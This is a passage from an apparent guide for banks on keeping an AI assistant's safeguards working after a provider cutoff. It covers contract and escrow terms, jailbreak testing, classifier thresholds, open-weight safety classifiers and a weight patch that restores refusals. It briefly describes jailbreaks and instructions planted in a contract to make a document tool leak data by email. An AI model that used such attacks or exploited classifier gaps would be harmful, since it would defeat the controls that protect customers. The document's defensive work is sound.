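Cursor, a rival coding tool, had more time. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy it for $60 billion and closed the purchase on August 14, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. On August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date.

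OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, would follow its terms of service. It said this was because Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and because Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI did not complain about Cursor's own conduct. It also wrote that it relies on custom contracts with large partners to provide for "safety at scale".

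Kitson's *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor* (2026) reports that Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. Musk replied, "I couldn't care less", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). Anthropic said within hours that it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor therefore had at least one other provider, so the case is poor evidence of what would happen to a bank with only one.

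OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which it called the maximum its contract allowed. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. November 12 is exactly 90 days after the sale closed, so the limit may have been 90 days, though OpenAI hasn't published the clause. If so, each day OpenAI spent deciding shortened Cursor's notice by a day. A better clause would set separate periods for the decision and the notice. For example, it might give the provider 30 days after a sale to decide whether to cancel, and require it to continue supply for 180 days after giving notice.

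During the notice period, OpenAI offered to keep supplying the models that Cursor already used, but not its next, more capable model, Astra. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. Cursor's European users therefore couldn't rely on those rules to get more time.

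OpenAI told developers on a help page that they could keep using its models in Cursor through their own accounts or a cloud partner. This worked only for certain functions on the user's own computer, and excluded features such as autocomplete and cloud agents. Switching could also change the safeguards, since hosts filter content differently. A company whose developers each choose their own route may have several sets of safeguards and no one monitoring all of them.

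On October 24, 송 (2026) reported in *커서는 11월 12일 오픈AI 모델 끊기고, 코덱스는 월 20달러에 GPT-6.1 쓴다* that OpenAI still planned to stop supplying its models to Cursor on November 12. It is unclear whether supply ended that day or talks changed the date.

### Contract terms that protect safety

A customer's safeguards can weaken during the notice period, even if it negotiated a long one. *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals*, a guide for customers by the law firm Morgan Lewis, recommends asking what the company would need from its provider to switch within 90 to 180 days. Cursor's notice was shorter than 90 days. The guide's suggestions include a defined transition period, support at prices agreed in advance, and handover of logs, test results and the configuration of guardrails.

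For a bank that wants its assistant to stay safe as well as available, these are the main terms to ask for, with the objections it should expect:

| Term | What the provider would promise | Why it may resist |
|---|---|---|
| Continued fixes | Jailbreak patches and classifier updates until supply ends | Engineers would spend time on a departing customer, and the provider might be liable if a fix failed |
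| Attack warnings | The same warnings as other customers, at the same time | Details of an unpatched attack could leak, perhaps to a competitor |
| Safeguards last | No classifier or monitoring goes off while the model still answers | Monitoring costs money, and the provider wants a free hand in an emergency |
| Test results | Copies of safety tests, including failures | Failures may reveal weaknesses that other customers share, or help someone sue |
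| Logs | The deployer's traffic, with safety flags and past incidents | Flags could help an attacker work out what the classifier misses, and logs contain personal data |

A contract that promises continued fixes needs to define them carefully. Providers often improve resistance to jailbreaks by releasing a new model, which a customer under notice may not get. OpenAI's decision about Astra is understandable, because a provider has good reason to withhold its most capable model from a customer it distrusts. But if the contract promises only "updates to the current version", the provider could keep that promise while putting every important improvement into the next version. The bank could instead ask for new classifiers on the old model, which wouldn't give it any new capability.

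Providers reasonably worry that a full description of a working jailbreak could be misused, especially if a rival has just bought the customer receiving it. The provider could instead send an updated classifier without the description, or say only which functions are at risk and should be switched off. Knowing which functions to switch off would be enough for the bank to stop its assistant from moving money while the bank looked for a better solution.

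The rule that safeguards are switched off last is meant to stop the provider from leaving the model running unprotected to save money or put pressure on the bank. It should still let the provider shut down the whole service in an emergency. If an invoice is in dispute, the bank could pay the amount to a neutral third party so that the provider has no reason to withhold a patch over it. The EU's Data Act is a useful guide for the wording, since it requires a cloud provider to keep security high while a customer is switching away.

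Handover is the easiest term to improve. If the provider delivers logs and test results every month, the bank won't have to request three years of them from a company that is bankrupt or in a dispute with it. Regular delivery also shows whether the provider is still running the tests. The bank will want the test prompts and expected answers as well as the scores, so that it can run the same tests on a fallback model. A provider worried about leaks could agree to share the prompts with only a few named people.

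These terms offer little protection if the provider can break them at almost no cost. Many software contracts cap the provider's liability at the fees paid over a recent period, which for a small customer may be less than the cost of keeping one engineer assigned to it. The bank should ask for a higher cap on the safety terms and for the right to seek a court order enforcing them. A court can refuse to grant one, as happened when Nayara sought to have SAP's support restored.

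In an insolvency, the trustee can reject all of these promises together, leaving the bank with only what it already holds. This is another reason for monthly delivery and for an escrow agreement whose release conditions include a failure to deliver fixes. The bank shouldn't rely on a clause that ends the contract when the provider files for bankruptcy, because US law generally makes such clauses unenforceable. A condition based on missed fixes can take effect earlier, while the provider is solvent and still has staff who can help.

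### Early signs of a cutoff

A provider in trouble has reasons to hide it, but some signs are visible from outside:

- **Slower fixes.** The bank reports a jailbreak and waits a month for an answer that used to take two days. It can also run a set of recently published jailbreaks every month and record how many still work.
- **Departures.** The safety contact leaves and nobody replaces them, or several safety staff announce new jobs within a few weeks.
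- **Money trouble.** The provider asks for a year's payment in advance, restates its revenue, loses a funding round or falls out with a lender.
- **Hosting trouble.** Outages become more common, or the provider suddenly moves to a cheaper host.
- **A change of owner.** A press report that one of the provider's rivals may buy the deployer should count, even if the deployer's managers think the deal is unlikely.
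- **Withheld models.** Other customers get a new version, and the deployer gets a vague answer about when it will follow.
- **New questions about use.** The provider asks who the end users are, demands a written assurance or starts competing with the deployer's product.

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. Safety staff change jobs at healthy companies, and a provider may delay a new model because it lacks chips. Slower fixes need the quickest response because they already reduce protection, whatever the cause. The bank could set a threshold in advance, such as two serious reports in a row that each go unfixed for 30 days, and start testing its fallback model when the provider crosses it.

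A change of owner gives the clearest dates to plan around. Cursor's managers knew in June that SpaceX had agreed to buy the company, and they knew or could have checked that their contract let OpenAI cancel after a sale. If they started preparing then, they had about five months before the shutoff date instead of 76 days. Before the bank agrees to any merger, its lawyers can check its contracts for the same clause and ask the provider to waive it as part of the deal.

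## Setting up escrow that includes the safeguards

Section 365(n) may give the bank a legal right to keep a model, but the bank also needs a copy of the model and the means to maintain it. It can try to arrange both through escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the provider's materials and hands them over if agreed events occur. *Software Escrow* (Ryan and Sweet, 2024) traces the practice to the 1980s, when customers wanted protection in case a software supplier went out of business. Ryan and Sweet work for an escrow company. At least two of its competitors now sell a version for AI, and the kind of deposit they describe might let the bank restart its assistant but could lack much of what the bank needs to keep the assistant safe.

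### From deposit to delivery

The provider, the deployer and an escrow agent sign an agreement. It lists what the provider will deposit, how often the provider will update the deposit, and the release conditions, which are the events that entitle the deployer to receive it. The deployer usually pays the agent, because a provider close to bankruptcy may stop paying the fees, and the agent may then refuse to release anything. Lawyer Heather Meeker gives this reason in a guide excerpted in *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*, a chapter of a Cambridge University Press textbook.

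After the provider uploads its files, the agent's engineers check that the files are complete and usable. If the bank later believes that a release condition has occurred, it asks the agent for the deposit. The agent notifies the provider, which then has a fixed period, called the dispute window, to object. If the provider doesn't object, the agent delivers the files and the bank's engineers rebuild the system.

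An objection can delay delivery for a long time. Escrow agents don't want to be sued for releasing secrets, so any objection is usually enough to block release until a court orders it, according to *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*. A one-month dispute window therefore means a one-month wait only if nobody objects.

Raymond's *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* describes a less common arrangement called demand release. The agent hands over the deposit as soon as the customer asserts that a release condition has occurred, and a provider that disagrees must then go to court. Providers have good reason to refuse this for weights, because a court can order the bank to delete its copy but can't easily check that no other copies exist. The bank could propose demand release for the classifiers and safety tests, and fast arbitration for the weights.

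### A deposit for running the model safely

Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) lists what the company would hold for an AI system: weights, descriptions of the training data, training settings, hardware requirements and access keys for any outside model. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* adds prompts, earlier versions and the configurations that connect the model to other systems. Neither list includes safety classifiers, monitoring rules or jailbreak tests. Both pages are advertisements, so they show what a deployer can buy but provide no evidence that anyone has restored a large model from escrow.

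The bank should ask for more:

| Item | What the provider deposits | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact model version, the software that runs it and the hardware it needs | The assistant doesn't start, or its answers differ from those the bank tested |
| Safety classifiers | The classifiers and the thresholds at which they block | The only protection left is the model's own training |
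| System prompts | The standing instructions given to the model, including any the provider adds | The assistant discusses subjects or takes actions that the bank had ruled out |
| Monitoring rules | The patterns that raise an alert, and what staff do about each one | Forty attempts by one attacker look like forty unrelated messages |
| Known-jailbreak tests | Every confirmed attack, with the correct response | Nobody can tell whether the rebuilt safeguards work |
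| Evaluation results | Scores, failures and test conditions | Engineers can't tell an old weakness from a mistake in the rebuild |
| Retraining code and data | The classifier's written rules, its training examples and the scripts | The classifier can't learn to block new attacks |
| People | Names of engineers who can operate the system, and terms for hiring them | The bank has files that nobody on its staff understands |

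Thresholds are easy to overlook. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the system blocks those above a threshold. If the provider's threshold was 0.2 but the bank's engineers assume it was 0.5, harmful requests that score 0.3 will now get through, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The bank may not notice, because customers will also see fewer false alarms and complain less.

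A provider may have no right to deposit training data that it licensed from someone else. The missing data matters less for safety than for retraining the whole model, which the bank is unlikely to do. For safety, the bank mainly needs the classifier's training data, which is much smaller, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a classifier can learn to block a new jailbreak from very few examples.

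The bank also needs permission to change what it receives. Escode's standard terms allow the customer to use released code only for internal support, and the bank should make sure that this includes retraining a classifier. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the technical-data rights the US military normally buys cover operating and maintaining equipment, but usually not upgrading it. Government auditors reported in 2006 that a lack of technical-data rights had limited the services' maintenance plans for aircraft including the C-17 and F-22. The Pentagon now wants contractors to grant it the rights to modify and upgrade AI systems with or without their help.

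An escrow deposit doesn't give the bank access to the provider's engineers, but the contract can name two or three of the provider's staff and, once a release occurs, waive any confidentiality or non-compete terms that would stop them from working for the bank. The provider should update the names with each deposit, because the people on the list may leave before the company fails.

Some deposits contain much less than the customer expects. If the bank's supplier built its product on a larger company's hosted model, the deposit may contain an access key to that model instead of the model's weights. The key is useless if the larger company closes the account. Meeker describes a similar "flow-down problem", in which a supplier probably can't grant its customers rights to code that belongs to someone else. Before signing, the bank should ask which parts of the system its supplier licenses from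 others.

### Testing the deposit

Codekeeper sells three levels of verification. The lowest level uses automated scans to confirm that the files are present and undamaged. The middle level also tracks changes to the model and its training data. At the highest level, engineers try to rebuild the system in an isolated environment and check that the models load, the prompts execute and the connected workflows run.

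A deposit without any safety classifiers could pass all these checks. The rebuilt assistant might seem better than the original, since it would refuse fewer requests. The bank should have the engineers run the known-jailbreak tests and a batch of ordinary customer requests on both the rebuilt system and the live one. If the live system blocks 980 of 1,000 attacks and the rebuilt one blocks 700, either a file is missing or a threshold is wrong.

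The bank should also test whether the engineers can change the system. It could give them a jailbreak that isn't in the deposit and time how long they take to retrain the classifier, test it and put it into service. Sangfor's staff needed 40 to 90 hours to do this by hand for their own classifier. Engineers working from another company's notes will probably take longer, and the bank should find out how much longer while it can still ask the provider questions.

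### How far behind the safeguards will be

If the provider makes a deposit every quarter and fails at a random time, the latest deposit will be 1.5 months old on average. The dispute window adds one month and rebuilding adds half a month, so the safeguards will be about three months out of date when the assistant restarts. At the earlier illustrative rate of 0.2 successful new bypasses a month, attackers will have found 0.6 on average by then, with about a 45% chance of having found at least one.

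Different arrangements change the result considerably:

| Arrangement | Months behind at restart | Expected new bypasses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly deposits, one-month window | 3 | 0.6 | 45% |
| The same, but the provider missed its last deposit | 6 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Daily deposits, one-month window | 1.5 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Daily deposits, demand release | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10% |
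| Quarterly deposits, a year in court | 14 | 2.8 | 94% |

The missed deposit is more likely than it looks, because a failing provider that is laying off its safety staff will probably also neglect its escrow deposits. Meeker lists out-of-date deposits among the long-standing problems with software escrow, along with poor documentation and customers who lack the staff to use what they receive.

Escode and Codekeeper both offer automatic daily updates. The provider would have to send the weights only when it released a new version. The classifiers, thresholds and tests change more often but are much smaller files. However, daily deposits won't keep the safeguards up to date if the provider stops updating them. If it stopped patching in March, the agent will receive the March versions every day until June.

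The bank can also repair some of the damage before it restarts the assistant. If the provider deposits each jailbreak on the day its staff confirm it, the bank's engineers can retrain the classifier on those examples while they rebuild the rest. Jailbreaks that attackers discover after the provider fails won't be in the deposit, so the bank will need another source of warnings about them.

### Release conditions

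Providers and customers often argue most about release conditions. According to the National Law Review, providers typically try to limit them to bankruptcy or going out of business. Meeker writes that a Chapter 7 filing is a "ubiquitous" condition and seldom controversial. However, a condition that depends on bankruptcy alone may not hold up in court.

Once a bankruptcy case begins, section 365(e) of the US Bankruptcy Code bars anyone from changing a right or duty under an unfinished contract "solely because of" a clause that depends on the provider's insolvency, its bankruptcy filing or the appointment of a trustee. A trustee could argue that releasing the deposit because the provider filed would break this rule.

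Lawyers have disagreed for decades about using bankruptcy as a release condition. Raymond cites two practitioners' guides from the 1980s that warned against it, and an American Bar Association draft from 1992 that included it. Section 365(n), which Congress passed after the guides and before the draft, protects a customer's right to obtain the licensed property from "another entity", which could be an escrow agent. It doesn't specify whether this protection overrides section 365(e). In 2007, Raymond knew of no court decision on the question. He thought that Congress's intentions favoured release, but wasn't confident that courts would agree.

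Raymond suggests two safer conditions, neither of which Section 365(e) forbids: the trustee's rejection of the licence, and the provider's serious breach of the licence or maintenance agreement. A condition based on missed safety updates is of the second kind.

This condition is firmer, but a bankruptcy filing can still delay or prevent release. The filing automatically stops others from taking the bankrupt company's property, which may include the deposit. In the 1987 *Computer Communications* case, a buyer tried to end its contract with a bankrupt supplier, relying partly on a clause that required only notice and a partial payment. The Ninth Circuit held that the buyer should have asked the bankruptcy court first, and the buyer had to pay punitive damages. A bank that wants the deposit after a filing should ask the court before the agent delivers anything. If the trustee keeps the contract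 and makes up the missed updates, the bank may have little basis for demanding release.

The trustee might also sell the model. In 2003 the Seventh Circuit allowed a bankrupt landlord to sell land free of a tenant's rights, even though the Bankruptcy Code protects tenants in a section similar to 365(n). Raymond cites a concern that courts could treat technology licences the same way. The bank should watch for a proposed sale and ask the court to protect its rights before approving the sale.

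Providers are wary of conditions based on poor maintenance, especially when the contract is vague about what maintenance they owe. The bank can make the condition specific by using the same threshold it uses for testing its fallback model, which is two serious reports in a row left unfixed for 30 days. It can also make a missed deposit a release condition, which is even simpler because the agent can confirm it from its own records. Escode lists failure to deposit and the end of security patches among its common release conditions. Codekeeper suggests a condition for performance that stays below an agreed benchmark, and the bank could use its monthly jailbreak test as that benchmark.

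VITA's *Bankruptcy of supplier*, from Virginia's procurement manual, recommends a separate escrow agreement which states that it is "supplementary to" the licence, because section 365(n) uses that phrase. The law firm Finnegan recommends granting the licence to the deposited material immediately, even though the customer can use the material only after release. Section 365(n) preserves only the rights a customer already had, so a promise to grant a licence later may be worthless. The material must also exist on the day of the bankruptcy filing, according to the Senate report on section 365(n), so a classifier that the provider's staff were still training that day probably wouldn't qualify.

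### Objections to depositing the weights

An escrow deposit creates another copy of the model for someone to steal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, and warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and distribute the model widely. A complete deposit would be an even better target than the weights alone, because it also contains a tested collection of jailbreaks. The escrow agent should store the jailbreaks separately, under a different key, and release them only to named people.

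Encryption can reduce the risk. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI on specially isolated hardware, published an open standard called Weight Custody Manifest (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Under this standard, the weights stay encrypted until a computer proves that its hardware and software match conditions the provider has approved. A bank could store the encrypted weights on its own machines in advance, so the escrow agent would only have to release a key.

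The standard is at an early stage. OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on real chips, but the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Pogorelec also notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on this kind of hardware, and that a valid signature doesn't rule out that an attacker has already extracted the signing key.

Such a lock could also cause a cutoff. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, the computer must keep renewing its authorisation, and must stop serving the model and erase the key if the authorisation lapses. In Siddique's demonstration, the software holding the key also withheld it from a system whose software had changed. If the classifier is part of the approved software, retraining it to block a new jailbreak could leave the bank unable to start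 the model. The escrow agreement should therefore let the agent renew the authorisation and approve safety changes after a release, without the provider's signature.

Escrow is least useful against a government order, because the agent may need the same export licence as the provider to send controlled weights to a European bank. Using an agent in Europe doesn't reliably solve this, because US rules can also restrict transfers between foreign holders of American technology. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* reports that the Commerce Department, in its letter lifting the controls on Anthropic, reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, but defined no criteria for doing so. The law firm adds that the letter offered nothing to the customers who had lost access.

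Escrow costs far less than running the model. Escode charges between £2,150 and £3,100 for setup and the first year, plus £1,500 to more than £15,000 for verification. Providers rarely publish the size of their best models, but suppose one has a trillion weights of one byte each. The weights alone would take up the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so in practice the bank would need two eight-chip servers. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, these would cost about $420,000 a year, excluding staff. The bank could wait until a release to rent them, but the provider's other customers might be looking for chips in the same week.

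### Would a frontier provider agree?

A search of news, legal and research sources found no public case of a frontier provider (a company that makes the most capable models) agreeing to escrow its weights for a customer. Some private contracts may include such an agreement, but a deployer shouldn't plan on getting one.

The providers' own safety commitments are one obstacle. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, notes that in every policy it studied, the developer commits to protecting the weights of its more dangerous models from theft. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a developer that releases weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Giving one bank a copy under contract is much less risky than publishing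 the weights, but the provider would still lose that control.

Providers also have commercial reasons to resist escrow. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements Drafting and Negotiating*, they worry that a customer will fail to keep the material secret or will use it for something else. Customers also use the threat of release to pressure suppliers during arguments about support. Raymond observes that suppliers are most likely to have to accept escrow when a large customer is dealing with a small developer. The bank might therefore get a full deposit from a start-up with forty employees, but OpenAI or Anthropic could decline the contract.

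A customer that runs a provider's model on isolated machines already has the weights, so it needs a smaller deposit. That deposit should include the retraining materials, the tests, any decryption keys and the right to keep using them. The provider has less reason to refuse because it has already accepted much of the risk of theft.

### Other ways to get similar protection

If the provider won't deposit the weights, it may still deposit the safeguards. Morgan Lewis suggests asking for the prompts, test sets, logs and guardrail settings when a model can't move to a new supplier. The bank could use most of these with a fallback model. Tests for known jailbreaks would be especially useful, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. The bank could also reuse a classifier that checks only text, after resetting its thresholds, but not a probe that reads the old model's internal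 activity.

Providers may object to this too, because anyone with a copy of a classifier can practise getting past it without triggering an alarm. This is a serious concern in a contract dispute, when the classifier is still protecting other customers, but much less so if the provider has closed and nobody else uses it. The bank could accept a narrower deposit for disputes, containing the tests and monitoring rules, and ask for the classifiers only if the provider stops operating.

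A standby operator is another company with the rights, staff and computers to take over the model. Unlike an escrow agent, it could in principle keep improving the safeguards. Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is the closest real example. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said its customers needn't worry if OpenAI disappeared, because "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says OpenAI wouldn't have existed*. Nobody has had to test Nadella's claim, and he had an obvious reason to reassure customers.

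Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025. According to Lockwood's notes on the revised agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods end by 2030 at the latest. These methods don't include the weights or the code for running and fine-tuning the models, so Microsoft might be able to keep serving a model after 2030 but have less freedom to develop it further. Anthropic hasn't granted Amazon comparable rights to Claude, according to BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), which describes Amazon's cloud service mainly as a distribution channel. An ordinary deployer can't negotiate a standby arrangement on this scale, but it can ask cloud providers what rights they have to a model before choosing where to buy it.

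Escrow companies also sell continuity for hosted services. Escode offers to hold recent copies of the data, scripts for rebuilding the service and the administrator passwords to the provider's cloud account. It can also keep a standby copy of the service. The weights can stay where they are, so the bank doesn't have to store them. But someone still has to pay the cloud bill, and anyone who stole the passwords might reach every other customer's data. The restored service would also lack the provider's safety staff. This arrangement could suit a small provider that rents all its computers from one cloud company, but it is hard to see how an escrow agent could take over a service with hundreds of millions of users.

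The bank could instead download an open-weight model now and keep it ready. It wouldn't need the provider's consent or have to wait out a dispute window, and its engineers could test the model long before they needed it. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* points out that a company running its own model may still depend on outside security updates and licence terms. The analyst firm Futurum Group warns in *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* that many companies can't readily run one themselves.

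A bank that uses a frontier provider's hosted model can probably get no more than a safeguards-only deposit, paired with an open-weight model. The assistant would be less capable, and the bank's engineers would have to fit the deposited classifiers to the open-weight model before a cutoff, while the provider's staff could still help.

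## Running the system without the provider

Even a bank with a good escrow agreement may wait a month or more for the deposit, and its assistant may be answering customers in the meantime. Unless a law or government order settles the matter, someone at the bank has to decide on the first day whether to let the assistant continue, restrict it or stop it.

### Continue, restrict or stop

The decision depends mainly on how much harm a failed safeguard could do, who can access the system, what tools it controls, and how much harm switching it off would do. The table applies these criteria to three systems: the bank's chatbot, an internal tool that answers employees' questions about documents, and a hospital aid that helps nurses decide which patients to see first.

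| | Public chatbot | Internal document tool | Hospital triage aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if a safeguard fails | Stolen money, help for fraudsters | Leaked contracts or staff records | A seriously ill patient waits too long |
| Who can reach it | Anyone | Employees, and outsiders whose documents it reads | Nurses, and patients through what they report |
| Tools it controls | Payments | Document search, perhaps email | The order of the queue |
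| Harm from switching it off | Longer phone queues | Slower work | Delayed care on a busy night |
| Decision | Restrict at once; stop if nobody can review its use | Continue without email | Restrict to a second opinion, then stop when staffing allows |

Most of the danger from the chatbot comes from its payment tool. At the earlier illustrative rate, there is an 18% chance that a working bypass appears in the first month. If a thief could use it to take $500,000 before anyone noticed, the expected loss would be $90,000. If sending customers back to the bank's ordinary payment app would cost $20,000 in extra phone calls, the bank should disconnect the chatbot from payments straight away. The chatbot can keep answering questions about card charges while the bank looks for a replacement.

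The document tool can probably keep running, because the company knows its users and many employees rely on it. An outsider could still plant instructions in a contract that the tool reads. Those instructions can do little if the tool only shows text to the employee who asked, but they could cause a serious leak if the tool can also send email.

Expected losses are a poor guide when one failure could kill someone, as in the hospital. Few people have a reason to jailbreak a triage aid, so the bigger danger is an ordinary fault that the provider would have fixed, or a new illness whose symptoms the model ranks as mild. As a compromise, nurses could record their own ranking first, and the aid could then move a patient up the queue but never down. Moving one patient up still delays others, so the hospital should return to its usual triage method as soon as it has enough staff.

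Restricting a system is often the best first step because managers can lift the restrictions later. They should stop the system altogether if people outside the organisation can reach it, a single answer could do irreversible harm, and people can do the work some other way.

### The first day, week and month

| Time | Main work | How the bank knows it is done |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Confirm which safeguards have stopped, remove risky tools and permissions, save logs and settings, approve seven more days | Jailbreak test results are on file and a test payment fails |
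| First week | Require customers to log in, limit messages per account, start local logging and review, try out a substitute classifier | Named reviewers have dealt with the previous day's flags |
| First month | Retrain the classifier, repeat the jailbreak tests every week, test the fallback model, set a final date | A manager has signed an approval that expires |

A missing classifier may produce no error message, so the bank's engineers should run their known-jailbreak tests on the first day. If the system blocks far fewer attacks than it did last month, a classifier has probably gone offline.

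To remove the payments tool, the engineers should cancel the assistant's login to the payments system. Telling the model not to make payments is a much weaker protection, because a jailbreak may get it to ignore the instruction. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) sorts protections for agents (AI systems that take actions) into layers: the model, the guardrails around it, the harness (the software that operates the agent) and the tools. After a cutoff, the bank may be unable to change the model, but it usually controls the tools and much of the harness.

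*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) offers a useful design for the local logs. Four checks around a small language model decide whether to admit a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to answer it, and whether to release the answer. The system logs every decision, including decisions to let something through, with the rule and evidence behind it. A reviewer can therefore see which check an attack got past.

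The checks also need to share information. When Zhou and colleagues stopped passing the evidence to the final check, the accuracy of its decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. At the bank, a final check without access to the current list of fees can't distinguish a correct fee from an invented one.

Every approval to keep running the assistant should have an expiry date, and the bank should switch the assistant off on that date unless a named manager renews the approval. Otherwise the bank may simply carry on, as many of Kaspersky's US customers did after their updates ended. The earlier formula can suggest a final date. If managers will accept a 25% chance that a working bypass has appeared, they can solve 1 − exp(−0.2t) = 0.25, which gives t = 1.4 months, or about six weeks after the cutoff. The much higher rate based on Sangfor's experience gives just over two days. Because these estimates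 are so far apart, a bad result in the weekly jailbreak tests should end the approval early.

### Open-weight safety classifiers

If the provider's classifiers have stopped working or are no longer updated, the bank can install an open-weight one. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the AI company Reflection released in November. It scores each request and answer from 0 to 1 in 14 categories of harm, and it runs on a single H100 chip.

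Ovalle and colleagues compared it with seven other open models, setting each one to flag at most 5% of safe items. These are the results for the models built specifically as safety classifiers:

| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught | Drawback for a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 78.6% | 93.2% | English chat only; fixed categories |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 66.1% | 35.4% | Writes long reasoning before each verdict |
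| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 62.3% | 31.0% | The same, and needs more memory |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 45.2% | 65.6% | Uses its own definitions of harm |
| Shieldstral-3B | 40.4% | 65.7% | Misses most harmful requests at this setting |

Reflection built both the test and its classifier, Iris, around the same list of harms, which gave Iris an advantage. Its fraud results should still interest the bank: Iris caught 77 of 88 harmful requests and all 75 harmful answers. It caught only 61% of harmful requests about chemical weapons. Iris was better at spotting harmful answers than harmful requests, so the bank should check what its assistant writes as well as what customers ask.

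A bank that serves customers in several languages could try the multilingual classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). Its larger version has an average F1 score of 92.1 on public tests and misses 7.7% of harmful prompts. Public scores are becoming less informative, though. Ovalle and colleagues found that many models now score above 95 on several of these tests. In *GuardNet* (2026), one widely used attack detector had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 examples it hadn't seen. This result supports Young's suspicion that some classifiers had trained on public prompts.

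Young found two other problems. The LlamaGuard classifiers let through nearly all harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 held up best on new prompts, but it and an Nvidia classifier sometimes wrote harmful content instead of returning a verdict. The bank's software should accept only the expected labels from a classifier and treat any other output as a reason to block.

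Classifiers trained on chat do especially badly at supervising agents. On one agent test in *BraveGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard caught 15.8% of unsafe behaviour, and a version retrained on agents' actions caught 63.9%. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has the opposite fault, wrongly flagging 96% of harmless agent content. Semalith is a competing product, so the bank should check that figure itself. Until better classifiers are available, removing an agent's tools is safer than relying on a substitute classifier to monitor how it uses them.

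The bank also has to choose the score at which its classifier flags a conversation, using a labelled sample of its own conversations. The sample needs to be large because, at a false-flag rate of 0.5%, 2,000 harmless conversations would produce only about ten false flags, and a few hundred might produce none.

### Retraining on the deployer's own incidents

An open-weight classifier won't recognise every trick people try on the bank, so engineers will want to retrain it on the bank's own incidents. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's staff collect at least 30 examples of each new threat, which language models use to generate about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. For a new category such as gambling, the harmless conversations are also about gambling, so that the classifier learns to block requests for help placing bets but not requests for help quitting.

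The training takes about six hours on eight H100 chips and would cost roughly $150 at the earlier assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. Finding the examples may be harder. If the bank's reviewers find three a week, they will need ten weeks to reach 30. The bank can start with fewer, as Peng and colleagues did, but a single example may not represent an attack well.

Sangfor generates its training conversations with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, partly because any one model refuses some of the requests. A bank that has lost its provider should check that it can still use other models to generate these conversations. It should also expect gaps in coverage, because Sangfor's system handles only single exchanges and can't learn from an attack spread over a long conversation. The one threat that Sangfor's staff had to take over used a language with little training data.

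An attacker could also try to corrupt the examples that the bank learns from. At Sangfor, a person confirms each new threat before training begins. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes further precautions for a system whose operators mostly update written rules instead of retraining the classifier. The operators limit how many examples come from any one source, test each change on held-out examples, and don't let the program that proposes a change approve it. Rewriting rules is probably easier for a bank with few engineers, but Iris doesn't use written rules, so the bank would need a classifier that does, such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

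### Patching the model's weights

A bank that holds the weights can also change the model itself. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tests a patch meant to restore the caution that open-weight models lose through fine-tuning, without further training.

To make it, they run the original safety-trained model on harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal activity at the end of each prompt. Subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, v, that they associate with safety. They then add a small change to some of the fine-tuned model's weight matrices:

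ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

Here W is the existing matrix, v has length 1 and λ sets the strength of the patch. The change strengthens the part of the matrix's output that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ = 0.2, the setting for the smaller models, that part becomes 20% stronger. The main version uses a separate v for each layer. The calculation took one or two minutes on a single chip for small models. Engineers can remove the patch if it causes problems.

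Han and Takahashi scored the models from 0 to 100 in four areas, with higher scores always better. The table gives the average change after the patch, in points:

| Models | Number tested | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
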